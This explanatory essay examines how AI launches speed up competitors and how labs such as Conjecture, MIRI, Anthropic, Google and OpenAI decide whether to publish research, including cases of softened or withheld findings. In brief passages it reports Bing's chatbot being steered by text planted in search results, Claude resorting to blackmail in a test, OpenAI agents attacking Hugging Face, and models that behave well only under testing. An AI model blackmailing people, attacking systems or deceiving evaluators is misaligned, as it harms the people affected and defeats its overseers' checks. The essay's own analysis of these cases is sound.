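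Google's plan had changed within three weeks of ChatGPT's launch. ITPro's *Google "upends" internal teams to counter threat posed by ChatGPT* relayed a *New York Times* report, based on internal memos and audio, that Google had reassigned people from research, trust and safety, and other departments to build AI products until a conference expected in May. According to The Decoder's summary of press reports, Google then planned more than 20 AI products for 2023 and wanted generative AI in every major service with over a billion users within months. Google also risked losing a contract that Fortune (2023) valued at $3 billion a year, because Samsung was reportedly considering replacing Google with Microsoft's Bing as the default search engine on its phones. The reassignment of trust and safety staff matters as much as the number of products, because it suggests that a launch can weaken a rival's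 safety work while speeding up its products.

It is harder to say how much of this would have happened anyway. According to NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too*, Google's CEO, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2025 that without ChatGPT the company would probably have launched its own chatbot "maybe a few months down the line". He has an interest in making Google look close behind, though he also admitted that its chatbot still had many problems and would have been risky to release. His account is plausible, since Anthropic was also holding back a chatbot, Claude, in 2022. But Pichai added that Google had since started its Gemini models and merged its two AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind. A merger like that affects research for years, so if ChatGPT caused it, the effects of the launch went beyond the timing of a few releases.

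The most careful attempt at a numerical estimate for investors comes from an early 2023 argument between Paul Christiano and Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong. Christiano, the safety researcher whom the OpenAI Foundation later appointed, had helped develop the method of training models on human ratings that OpenAI used for ChatGPT. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) defended that work against the charge that it had sped up AI, and Habryka disagreed in the comments.

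Habryka guessed that ChatGPT had the effect of about $10 billion of extra investment in making AI more capable. Christiano objected that the public had not noticed how good language models had become, and that without ChatGPT they would have noticed by the release of GPT-4 at the latest, in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT came out. He thought it made more sense to ask how many dollars of investment ChatGPT's launch had moved forward, and by how long.

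Habryka and Christiano came closer to agreement once they discussed total investment in AI. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Habryka put the total for 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, of which $10 billion is 2 to 5 per cent. Christiano was willing to accept an increase of that size. He estimated that it would bring the most advanced AI forward by one or two weeks, and that the whole launch would do so by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated eight to sixteen weeks, because he expected the new money to go more directly into building general AI and saw a small chance that the launch had made the race much worse. Another commenter thought Habryka's total was far too high and suggested about $50 billion for the major companies. But $10 billion is a larger share of a smaller total, so this correction doesn't settle the matter in Christiano's favour.

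All these figures are guesses, since nobody can observe how 2023 would have gone without ChatGPT. But two well-informed people who disagreed strongly both put the speedup from ChatGPT, which Habryka called by far the most successful AI product to date, at between one week and four months. An ordinary launch should have a much smaller effect. Suppose the accounting assistant from the earlier case attracts $500 million of investment that would not otherwise have gone into AI. That is 0.1 to 0.25 per cent of Habryka's total, and at Christiano's rate for converting investment into time, it brings powerful AI forward by less than a day. The estimate would change if the assistant led a large competitor to reorganise itself, as ChatGPT may have done, so the reviewer should spend most of their time on that possibility.

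Rivals still react to each other in this way. In December 2025, Google's Gemini 3 led Sam Altman to declare a "code red" at OpenAI, *Fortune* reported, and his memo promised a new reasoning model for the following week. OpenAI must have had that model nearly ready, so Gemini 3 could have affected little more than the model's launch date.

### Whether speeding up AI is bad

A company that has estimated a speed-up in weeks still has to judge whether those weeks matter. In his 2023 essay, Karnofsky argued that the world was not ready for AI powerful enough to transform society, and he put the chance of such AI arriving within ten years at 10 per cent or more. He concluded that, by default, the fewer flashy demos and breakthrough papers a company puts out, the better.

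Extra time before powerful AI arrives helps only if people use it to reduce the risks. Christiano made this point about his own research, which he guessed had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He thought that bringing forward a public awakening like the one after ChatGPT by a week did little harm, because so few people were working to reduce the risks in 2018. By the same reasoning, a week matters more today, because OpenAI alone now has a large safety staff.

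Christiano also thought that holding AI back could backfire. If useful systems stay hidden, people underestimate the technology for longer, and investment then arrives in a rush when they find out. He would rather see the first transformative models cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion, because a field that already spends heavily has less room for a sudden jump. This is a serious objection to keeping a far better model unreleased for two years, but a weak one to withholding a training method that rivals will find in six months, because little pent-up investment would build up in that time.

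In early 2023, some people already thought it was too late to avoid hype. Karnofsky replied that the public soon moves on to other stories and that investment had plenty of room to grow. He was right about investment. By December 2025, OpenAI alone was counting on raising another $100 billion, according to *Fortune*. The objection is stronger now because one more impressive demo increases investment by a smaller proportion. But it concerns only the size of the effect, which a company can estimate for each launch.

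Launches also tell the public what AI can do. Business Insider (2024) reported that even Pichai said that year he had been surprised by the sudden public interest, so people outside the industry are unlikely to have expected it. One commenter on Christiano's post expected the shock to increase support for regulation. Karnofsky worried that hype gives people a skewed picture, and he doubted that society could adapt to dangers as they appeared if progress became explosive. A company can partly correct the skewed picture by publishing how often its accounting assistant makes mistakes alongside the video of its best month. But it can't tell voters about a new ability without also telling its rivals, and OpenAI's rivals lacked this information before GPT-3 in 2020. Leading developers already believe that larger models work better, so a similar announcement probably helps them less today. The case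 for informing the public is therefore stronger than it was when Karnofsky wrote.

A careful company also has to stay competitive, as Karnofsky accepted, but a launch may provoke competition that erodes its lead. ChatGPT put OpenAI ahead of Google, but three years later OpenAI had to respond to Gemini, although Google might have built Gemini anyway. A company that defends a launch as necessary to stay competitive should estimate how long its lead will last and name the safety work that the revenue will fund.

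Early release can also expose faults that a company's own tests miss. After Microsoft added a chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, to Bing in early 2023, users tried to steer it by getting their own text into the search results it read. Another commenter on Christiano's post noted that standard tests on fixed sets of questions didn't involve the search function, so they could not have shown how the chatbot would handle such text.

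In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) recommended early release and constant revision for AI risk management, chiefly for safety frameworks. He compared revising these frameworks with the way technology companies develop products, but he did not argue that AI products should come out earlier. The comparison doesn't carry over to decisions about speeding up AI development, because a rival that copies a rough safety policy does no harm, and a company can replace a bad policy without leaving new competitors behind.

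His essay does contain a better argument for learning from real systems, which is that solid evidence about some dangers may be impossible to get until models that clearly pose them exist. That is a reason to let people study such models, but a company can arrange this without a public launch. A few hundred outside testers with permission to attack Sydney might have found much of what its users found, and a trial of that size would have given investors and rivals far less to react to.

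## Deciding whether to publish a research result

Researchers who ask for a review nine days before their conference deadline have chosen a bad time. They have finished the paper, colleagues have read drafts, and a reviewer who wants changes will be blamed if they miss the conference. If someone reviews the project when it starts, there is no deadline to miss, and few people know enough to leak the method.

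Four organisations' rules are at least partly public. Conjecture, a small AI safety company in London, published its whole policy. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, announced a general rule, and Anthropic described its approach in a few sentences. Google DeepMind's rules are known mainly because staff talked to a newspaper.

### Flagging and sorting a project

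Under Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022), a project leader meets a coordinator when the project begins. The coordinator was the company's CEO, Connor Leahy. They establish what information the project covers, in what form it already exists, who knows it and who ought to know it. They then label the information *secret*, *private* or *public*. Only named individuals may know secret information, private information may be shared with particular groups, and public information may be shared with anyone.

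Conjecture's policy applies only to information that could speed up the development of artificial general intelligence. It explicitly excludes risks to the company's reputation, which makes it harder to withhold an embarrassing finding. The policy covers code and techniques that train models faster. It even covers the fact that Conjecture is using or interested in a published technique, because Conjecture believes such news draws attention to the technique.

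Sorting by field of research would be simpler but works badly, because safety research can also make models more useful or efficient. In 2023 Anthropic generally didn't publish research on making models more capable, but did publish its safety research. Training models on human ratings, which Anthropic counted as safety research, also made them much more useful to customers. Interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, looks safer still, but it can also inform new model designs. Stanford researchers credited progress in interpretability, including Anthropic's work, when they published Hyena, a model design meant to handle long texts with far less computing.

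In 2023, Anthropic said it treated no area of research as automatically safe to publish. It weighed the expected safety benefit of each release against the risk of acceleration, and had a formal review for difficult cases. It thought a detailed public account of what it considered safe would be irresponsible. That may be right, but it means outsiders can't tell whether the formal review has ever stopped a paper. Anthropic could publish the number of papers it reviewed, delayed and withheld each year without revealing their contents.

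AI safety researchers who have discussed such rules suggest sorting by the result itself, based on how much it contributes to something the field still lacks, how close it is to a usable method, and how surprising it is. Surprise matters because rivals will probably take longer to find a surprising idea, and the time they take affects the estimate of acceleration most. The training method from the deadline case is ready to use and saves 30 per cent of the computing, so it should get a full review even if it is only mildly surprising.

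### What happens if nobody decides

In November 2018, MIRI stopped publishing its research by default. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* reported that results would "remain internal-only unless there is an explicit decision to release" them, usually because someone expected a specific safety benefit. Under such a rule, even a harmless result stays secret unless someone argues for publishing it, whereas elsewhere researchers can publish unless a reviewer has a reason to stop them.

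Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that the experiment would at least produce data about the consequences. Those data have been hard to interpret. MIRI said in 2020 that the research programme behind the rule had made less progress than it had hoped, and MIRI has since moved mainly into public communication and policy. Secrecy may have slowed the research by cutting it off from criticism, or the ideas may have been poor. Outsiders can't tell which because they never saw the work.

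At Conjecture, too, any new project that could conceivably make AI more capable started as secret, and if an employee asked for secrecy, the coordinator had to justify refusing. A frontier AI company would do better with two defaults. It could keep methods that make training cheaper or models stronger internal unless someone makes a written case for publishing them, and publish findings about faults and dangers unless someone makes a written case for withholding them.

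### Who has to agree

Conjecture required every member of a private project to agree before making it public, and then a strong majority of trusted outsiders. Unanimity is hard to reach. If a project has eight members who would each approve 90 per cent of papers, and they judge independently, they will publish only about 43 per cent of their papers (0.9 to the power of 8). If instead any author may publish, the least worried author makes the decision. A single reviewer from outside the team, who must consult and give reasons, avoids both problems.

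A rule that requires outsiders amounts to a ban until somebody agrees to serve. Conjecture listed four people it was considering, including Paul Christiano and the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and said it was still approaching candidates. Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* (2022), a shorter version of the text, keeps the requirement but gives no names.

Google DeepMind researchers also have to persuade several people to publish a paper. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025, citing current and former researchers, that the company had tightened its vetting and introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. The newspaper presented the change as a way to protect Google's competitive lead. Rivals might need four to eight months to find a well-known internal method themselves, so a six-month embargo probably does slow the spread of ideas. A company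 that cared only about its lead would find the embargo just as useful, so its length is little evidence of Google's motive.

### Choosing between publication and silence

A reviewer who thinks a paper is too risky to publish in full has several options short of keeping it secret. The most common is to leave out the details others would need to reproduce the work. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its technical report described what the model could do but omitted its size, training data, hardware and training method, citing both competition and safety. Rivals still learned that such a model was possible, and other scientists could not check how OpenAI had built it.

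The value of a delay is easier to estimate. In the earlier estimate, publishing a method that rivals would find in six months had the lasting effect of bringing powerful AI forward by nine days, if the method made their research 5 per cent faster. Publishing four months later gives rivals the method only two months early, which reduces the lasting effect to three days. The drawback is that university groups with small budgets wait four months longer for the method.

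The company could also share the method with named parties, such as a few university groups that agree not to pass it on. Conjecture calculated that if each of 30 people has a 95 per cent chance of keeping the company's secrets, the chance that all of them do is 21 per cent. At 99 per cent each, it is 74 per cent. Cutting the group from 30 people to five, at 95 per cent each, would raise the chance from 21 to 77 per cent. The calculation assumes that people keep secrets independently of one another, which isn't quite true of colleagues, but it explains why Conjecture insisted on a written list of people for every secret.

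Conjecture's members had to discuss each new name with the project leader and give everyone already on the list a chance to object. If anyone objected, the coordinator decided. The coordinator could also veto someone all the members wanted. The list recorded which facts members could discuss more widely. Anyone who leaked deliberately, including a senior leader, would be dismissed. The coordinator judged whether a leak was deliberate, or the next person in line did if the coordinator was the suspect. Employees who made honest mistakes could expect leniency, which is sensible because a company can limit the damage only if people report leaks quickly.

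A company can also publish quietly, by posting the paper without a press release so that it is likely to go unnoticed among thousands of others. This can work for a result that is useful only to specialists who know what to look for, but it fails badly if someone notices the attempt to hide it. In 1979 the US Department of Energy went to court to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. The lawsuit made the article famous, and the government's case weakened when it emerged that a students' encyclopedia had printed some of the supposed secrets years before. A reviewer should search for earlier publications before restricting anything.

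### Deadlines, appeals and second looks

None of the four organisations has published a time limit for reviewers. A company might allow a week for routine papers and a month for difficult ones, with one extension if the reviewer explains what is missing. If the reviewer is late, the paper would still wait, but the delay would be escalated to the reviewer's manager. When a project was assigned a level in its first week, the final reviewer mostly has to check whether the results were as expected, so a month should be enough.

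Authors also need a way to appeal, and Conjecture offered none to an author whose colleague refused to let a project become public. A fair process would give the author the reviewer's written reasons and one appeal to a senior person who took no part in the first decision. Often the author will do better to propose a milder restriction than to argue that the risk is zero. The researchers who developed the training method, for example, might offer to publish the measured savings now and the algorithm in four months.

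A secret can also outlast the reason for keeping it. Each quarter, Conjecture reviewed its policy and asked project leaders to check that their lists were up to date, but it didn't require anyone to consider whether a secret still needed keeping. An embargo is better in this respect because it ends unless someone extends it. A company could set a review date whenever it decides to withhold a result, and it should bring that date forward if someone else publishes something similar.

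For that second look, the reviewer needs to know why the company withheld the result. Conjecture preferred staff to discuss secret and private projects aloud and avoid writing about them where possible. This reduces leaks, but it leaves no written forecast to check. A company would add little risk by keeping a page in a restricted folder with the estimate of acceleration and the date by which the reviewer expected rivals to catch up.

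### GPT-2 in stages

OpenAI predicted in its 2018 charter that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing. The first prominent test came on 14 February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a piece of text for several paragraphs. OpenAI worried that people would use it to produce misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate spam and abuse. It published the paper but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. It called the decision an experiment and promised to discuss it again in six months. It later released larger versions in stages.

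| Date in 2019 | Largest version anyone could download | What else OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | Published the research paper |
| May | 355 million | Offered larger versions to selected research partners |
| 20 August | 774 million | Reported on the first six months |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion (the full model) | Released material to help detect the model's text |

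During the staged release, partners at Cornell University found that 72 per cent of one group of readers judged articles written by GPT-2 credible, against 83 per cent for real articles from *The New York Times*. They later found that the full model's text scored only slightly higher for credibility than text from the 774-million-parameter version, which was a reason to expect little extra harm from releasing the full model. Partners at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

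In June, Connor Leahy, then a student in Munich, announced that he had replicated GPT-2, but he decided not to release his version. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated the model, and that month two graduate students at Brown University published their own version of the full model. OpenAI's release schedule therefore depended partly on whether people outside its control chose to withhold their versions.

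Many researchers complained that OpenAI had stirred up alarm about a model they could not examine. They had a point about publicity, since announcing that a model is too dangerous to release advertises it. The absence of misuse doesn't show whether the delay was worthwhile, because the model may have been harmless or the delay may have helped. The drawbacks were modest, though, because outside researchers waited at most nine months for the full model, and the fixed date for reviewing the decision kept the restriction from becoming permanent by neglect.

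### Attackers, defenders and general research

After GPT-2's release, Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, then at the University of Oxford, asked in a 2020 paper whether publishing AI research helps people who want to cause harm more than it helps people trying to prevent it. In computer security, disclosure often favours defenders, because once someone reports a flaw, the software's maker can send a patch to millions of machines. Shevlane and Dafoe argued that AI researchers cannot assume that publishing their own work will also favour defenders.

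Under their framework, a reviewer considers whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can put it to use. For defense, the reviewer considers how many people would look for a solution once they knew of the problem, whether a good solution exists, and how easily it can spread.

The answers for GPT-2 were mixed. A spammer could use the model without much skill, and no patch stops readers from believing what they read. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95 per cent of the full model's text, but OpenAI thought it was not accurate enough to rely on alone. If one text in a hundred came from the model and the detector misjudged 5 per cent of human writing, about five in six of the texts it flagged would be human-written.

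The framework works best when a reviewer can name an attack. The training method that uses 30 per cent less computing doesn't enable any particular attack, so defenders have nothing to fix. Rival companies, which mean no harm, gain the most from it, and safety researchers benefit from the same savings. The danger comes from everyone reaching more powerful AI sooner, and comparing what attackers and defenders gain doesn't account for that.

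Some AI safety researchers have suggested a different test for such cases. They treat safety and capability as two quantities, each with an unknown threshold, and hope that the world reaches the safety threshold first. Under this test, an author should publish only if the result adds more safety per unit of capability than the field's other research does. One objection is that if the field is heading for failure, publishing a result only slightly better than average mostly brings that failure sooner. Another is that no one can measure the two quantities. A reviewer would do better to estimate how many weeks the paper would speed up capabilities, and then ask separately what safety work it would make possible.

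### The 722 mathematics manuscripts

OpenAI faced a different kind of publication decision in autumn 2026, when an unreleased model began producing its own research. OpenAI started training the model on 28 August. By 21 September, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the model had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids move, and more than 100 other long-standing open problems. The pace surprised OpenAI's mathematicians, and staff discussed how to prepare the field.

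OpenAI did not say which of the other problems the model had solved or when the proofs would appear. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports some mathematicians' objection that they could not check such claims. The announcement gave mathematicians some warning, but rivals learned from it what a new model could do before mathematicians had anything to use. For those two weeks, it therefore brought most of the harm from acceleration and little of the scientific benefit.

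OpenAI sought advice on the release from a panel of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. OpenAI describes the panel as independent, though Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* says the company formed it. The panel urged AI companies to publish mathematical results promptly, to disclose the model, prompts and computing used, and not to turn breakthroughs into marketing.

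On 6 October OpenAI put 722 manuscripts in a public online repository, grouped into 372 families of related results. They came from an evaluation in which staff gave the model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI published only the results it judged significant, and a family can hold several results, so dividing 372 by 4,000 does not give the model's success rate.

According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the papers came with summaries of the model's reasoning for ten results, figures on how many problems the model had attempted, and many proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, an expensive version of the company's chatbot. OpenAI warned that results without a Lean proof might contain errors. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts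 From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI will publish corrections as new versions and keep the old ones public.

As Engadget reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, OpenAI did not publish the prompts or the computing time for each problem, though the panel had wanted both. It also withheld the model's name. OpenAI said nearly every paper had come from one prompt to one AI agent. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said people should treat that claim as unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results.

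OpenAI's decision to leave out the training method was defensible. A mathematician can check a proof without knowing how OpenAI trained the model that wrote it, and the method is what rivals would most want. Withholding the prompts is harder to justify. Publishing them would probably do little to help a competitor, and it would show how much human insight went into the questions.

The panel's role caused confusion. Engadget reported that the panel had confirmed the results, but according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*, the panel said that taking part was not validation and that mathematicians still had to examine the work. A company that consults outsiders on how to publish should state prominently what they did not check. The panel's published advice dealt mainly with mathematicians' needs. OpenAI had acknowledged in September that new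 mathematics may have a wide range of applications, and the manuscripts include improvements to important computer algorithms, but OpenAI mentioned no check for harmful applications in its October announcement.

### Publishing the pace of progress

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published figures that it had a clear commercial reason to keep. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, showed how well the company's models since GPT-3.5 predict text after pretraining, the first and largest phase of training. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. The measure, *perplexity*, depends on the probability that a model gives to each word or piece of a word (a *token*) before seeing it. Researchers usually report its logarithm, which is also called the loss:

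log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the actual first token, and n is the number of tokens. A lower value means better prediction. With natural logarithms, a value of 0.69 means the model's average uncertainty is the same as for a choice between two equally likely tokens.

Pachocki acknowledged that the figures give "competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this. He wanted developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross each one until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Developers could hardly agree on such limits while each kept its own figures secret. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he expected further transformative abilities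 at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7.

Rivals can learn from the figures, even though they contain no recipe. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) saw little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then a steep improvement from GPT-5.3 to GPT-6.2, with a further internal model ahead of that. A competitor that had given up on better pretraining would learn that it was producing gains again. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the curve was partly an artefact of measurement, which Mowshowitz doubted but could not rule out.

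Perplexity also has weaknesses as a basis for limits, and Pachocki named several himself. Companies measure it on different texts, and it misses gains from later training, such as the ability to reason at length, according to Mint's *Explained*. Davidmanheim adds that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word, which lowers their perplexity per token and would make them look closer to any limit than OpenAI's. A suspicious reader could see a commercial motive for basing limits on perplexity, though Pachocki listed the difficulty of comparing companies first among its problems.

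A company could also game a limit on pre-training perplexity. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a developer could build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would presumably be worse at predicting ordinary text than its abilities would suggest. They judge the proposal good but weaker than other ways of pacing AI development.

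Twelve days after OpenAI's release, Anthropic's chief science officer responded "in kind" by publishing Anthropic's own pretraining loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan noted that AI companies rarely share such data. OpenAI took a risk by going first, but it got a rival's figures in return, so its disclosure put it at less of a disadvantage than if Anthropic had published nothing. A reviewer who would not let their company publish such figures alone could propose that several companies publish on the same day. The companies would first agree on a text to measure loss on and a unit, such as loss per character, that doesn't depend on how each company splits text into tokens.

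## Preventing publication review from hiding unwelcome findings

Reviewers who can withhold dangerous results can also withhold embarrassing ones, and outsiders can't tell the difference because they never see the paper. Reviewers rarely have to block publication outright, because they can ask for softer wording, hold an unwelcome paper to a stricter standard than others, or advise a team not to start a study.

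Selective publication can mislead readers even if every published paper is accurate. Suppose a company's economists finish 20 studies, ten favourable to its products and ten unfavourable. If the company publishes all the favourable studies but only four of the unfavourable ones, 71 per cent of its published papers (10 of 14) will be favourable.

### Google's dispute with Timnit Gebru

In 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, wrote a paper with colleagues inside and outside the company on the risks of large language models. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) lists its main concerns as the electricity used in training, training data too large to check, research effort diverted from other approaches, and convincing text that could deceive people. Google already used such a model, BERT, in its search engine. Google objected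 to the paper's quality and did not argue that publishing it would be dangerous.

Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* published both sides' accounts. Gebru wrote that she had told the policy and public relations staff about the paper before she began it, and had sent a draft to more than 30 researchers. For two months, those staff only asked her for updates. Then her manager's manager called a meeting with about two and a half hours' notice and told her to retract the paper by 27 November. She later learned that her manager could read her the objections from a confidential document, but she was not supposed to know who had written them. She said she sent a detailed response, which Google ignored.

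Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told staff that the authors had shared the paper one day before the conference deadline, instead of the two weeks Google required, and had submitted it without waiting for feedback. Reviewers then found that the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. According to Dean, Gebru said she would leave unless Google met several conditions, including naming everyone he had consulted, and Google accepted her resignation. Gebru says Google fired her.

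Both accounts of the review could be largely true. Public relations staff may have known about the topic for months, while the formal reviewers received the finished paper a day before the deadline. Dean's complaint about the short notice was fair, but late submission is a better reason for a late review than for a retraction. Authors can also add missing references, and Emily Bender, a co-author at the University of Washington, told MIT Technology Review that she was open to doing so. The draft already cited 128 works and mentioned some of the research on efficiency and bias. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material but never for the quality of the literature review. If his experience was typical, Google held a critical paper to an unusual standard.

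Google's attempt to stop the paper drew attention to it. Web searches for "large language models" rose from almost nothing to their peak the following week, according to Tech Brew's *Emily M. Bender Talks Large Language Models and the Future of AI* (2021). A computer science conference accepted the paper. VentureBeat's *Researchers are starting to refuse to review Google AI papers* (2020) reported that some outside scientists had begun refusing to review Google's research.

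### The "sensitive topics" review

Three weeks after Gebru's departure, Reuters' *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020) reported that Google had added another layer of review that year. Google asked researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before pursuing any of dozens of topics, including the oil industry, China, religion and bias in Google's own services. The reporters, Dave and Dastin, could not establish whether Gebru's paper had gone through this review.

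They described changes to three papers. For a paper on recommendation systems, which services such as YouTube use, a senior manager told the researchers to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they should not hide from the real challenges. The draft had raised concerns about disinformation and unfair results. The published version said that such systems can promote accurate information and fairness, and it no longer mentioned any Google products. In a paper on translation, researchers softened a reference to mistakes by Google Translate at the reviewers' request.

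The third paper showed that language models can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from their training material. After researchers and reviewers exchanged more than 100 emails about it, Google published it without the draft's discussion of copyright and European privacy law. The authors kept the technical finding, although reviewers worried about misuse would have examined it most closely because someone might use it to extract personal data.

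Google declined to comment on the Reuters story. According to an internal page, Google adopted the policy because seemingly harmless projects increasingly raised "ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues". Dean said that Google supported research on AI ethics and had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the previous year. But four staff researchers told Dave and Dastin that they believed Google was starting to interfere with crucial studies of the harm technology might do. The number of papers published doesn't answer their complaint, because Google also published the three altered papers.

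### OpenAI's economic research

The allegations against OpenAI are harder for outsiders to assess because they concern research outsiders have not seen. In December 2025 *WIRED* reported that the company had become reluctant to publish unfavourable economic findings, such as those on jobs AI might replace, and that at least two employees had left over this. One was the economist Tom Cunningham. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, he wrote in a farewell message that the team was torn between serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm".

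Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, argued in an internal reply that the company should talk about hard subjects but should also build solutions to the problems it raises, because it puts AI into the world. A spokesperson defended the economists' work as rigorous and said it covered disruption as well as benefits.

Kwon's view is a reasonable aim for the company but would make a poor rule for publication, because an economist can measure job losses without knowing how to prevent them. A former OpenAI policy researcher said in 2025 that it had become much harder to publish work about a problem there without also offering a solution.

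Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* adds that OpenAI's chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, reports to Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, who is known for damage control. Chatterji's team had recently published a finding that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day. The finding may well be right, but people have more reason to doubt it when the executive above the team is responsible for the company's public standing. Gizmodo does not identify any paper that OpenAI blocked, so the claim that the company suppressed research rests mostly on former staff's descriptions of the atmosphere there.

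A company can restrict research without anyone setting out to hide a particular result. Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's policy research until 2024, wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that he wanted "more freedom to publish". He explained that OpenAI had become so prominent, and so many people examined its output from different angles, that he found it hard to publish on everything he considered important. His account is useful because he left on good terms and still called the company an exciting place for many kinds of work.

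Outside authors can also soften their work. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the AI safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research investigated. They then edited their report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* says they stood by their findings. But they acknowledged that, while writing, they had considered the risk of deterring companies from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents.

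### Safety methods that stay inside one company

A company can also do harm by withholding a successful result. If its researchers find a reliable way to detect models that behave well only during tests and don't publish it, a rival may release such a model, and other safety teams may spend months repeating the work. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, wrote in July 2025 that much of OpenAI's safety work was unpublished.

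Most of the reasons for not publishing are probably mundane. Papers take weeks to write, and many results are small. Anthropic researchers have described themselves as generally free to publish, though they said that teams weigh a paper's usefulness against the effort. But companies also have commercial reasons to keep quiet. Nur Ahmed, an AI researcher at the University of Arkansas, said that drug companies can protect published findings with patents, while AI companies often gain little from disclosure (Xu 2026, *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*). Another researcher said that nobody paid Google for the design behind today's language models, which it published in 2017. Sandhaus and colleagues found in 2025 that self-driving car companies were reluctant to share crash data, partly because they saw safety knowledge as a competitive advantage.

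Bad publicity also deters companies from publishing unwelcome findings. When Anthropic reported in 2025 that its model Claude had resorted to blackmail in a test scenario, much of the coverage treated this as a problem with Claude, although Anthropic's researchers soon found similar behaviour in other companies' models. A company can avoid such coverage by not running these tests or not publishing the results.

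The main argument against publishing every safety method is that some also make models more capable. Training on human ratings is the standard example. Work on *scalable oversight*, which helps people check AI output they could not judge alone, could have the same effect, because a better method for spotting bad answers can also be used to train a model to give good ones.

This is a good reason to examine such papers, but not to withhold safety research in general. Suppose a method for detecting deception also makes training 1.02 times as efficient. Under the earlier formula and growth rates, that equals four to seven days of progress in efficiency, compared with 2.4 to 3.9 months for the method that cuts computing by 30 per cent. A reviewer could reasonably publish the first and delay the second. Companies should therefore publish safety methods by default and make an exception only when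 someone estimates a substantial speed-up and explains why it outweighs the protection other developers would gain. Withholding a method doesn't guarantee slower progress, since the company that keeps it can still use it. Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Xu that both open and secret research might speed up the development of harmful models.

Some people propose that developers share sensitive safety work privately with each other, perhaps through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. This works well for a newly discovered way to bypass a model's safeguards, because rivals can use the warning to protect their own models. It works poorly for a training method that makes models stronger, because rivals would benefit while university researchers and the public would not.

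### Telling a hazard from an embarrassment

Suppose researchers test the accounting assistant from the earlier case and find that in 4 of 100 test months it invents an entry to make the accounts balance. They also find an instruction that makes it do this almost every time. The sales team wants to delay the paper until after the launch.

The reviewer can ask whether the company would withhold the same detail if the finding were flattering. If the assistant had invented no entries in 100 months, the sales team would advertise that, so the company has no good reason to hide that it invented four. Since people easily persuade themselves that they would have been consistent, the reviewer should ask for a favourable paper from which the company did cut a similar detail. Google would have had trouble finding one for its translation paper, unless its reviewers had also asked authors to play down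 how well Google Translate worked.

It also helps to write down the harm without mentioning reputation, in a sentence that states who would use the information, what they would do with it and whom they would hurt. "A dishonest bookkeeper could use the instruction to hide a theft" meets that standard. "Customers would lose confidence" does not, because customers should lose confidence in software that invents entries. "Competitors would benefit" is ambiguous, since it could refer to lost sales, which are not a hazard, or to faster development of powerful AI, which is.

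If a real harm remains, the company may be able to publish the conclusion without the details that would enable it. Here it could report the 4 per cent rate and say that a certain instruction raises it, but withhold the wording until engineers have fixed the fault. A forecast of job losses contains no such details, so a hazard reviewer would probably have nothing to remove. Withholding details works less well for new abilities, because rivals can learn a lot just from hearing that something is possible, as they did from GPT-3. Reports of faults seldom help rivals in this way.

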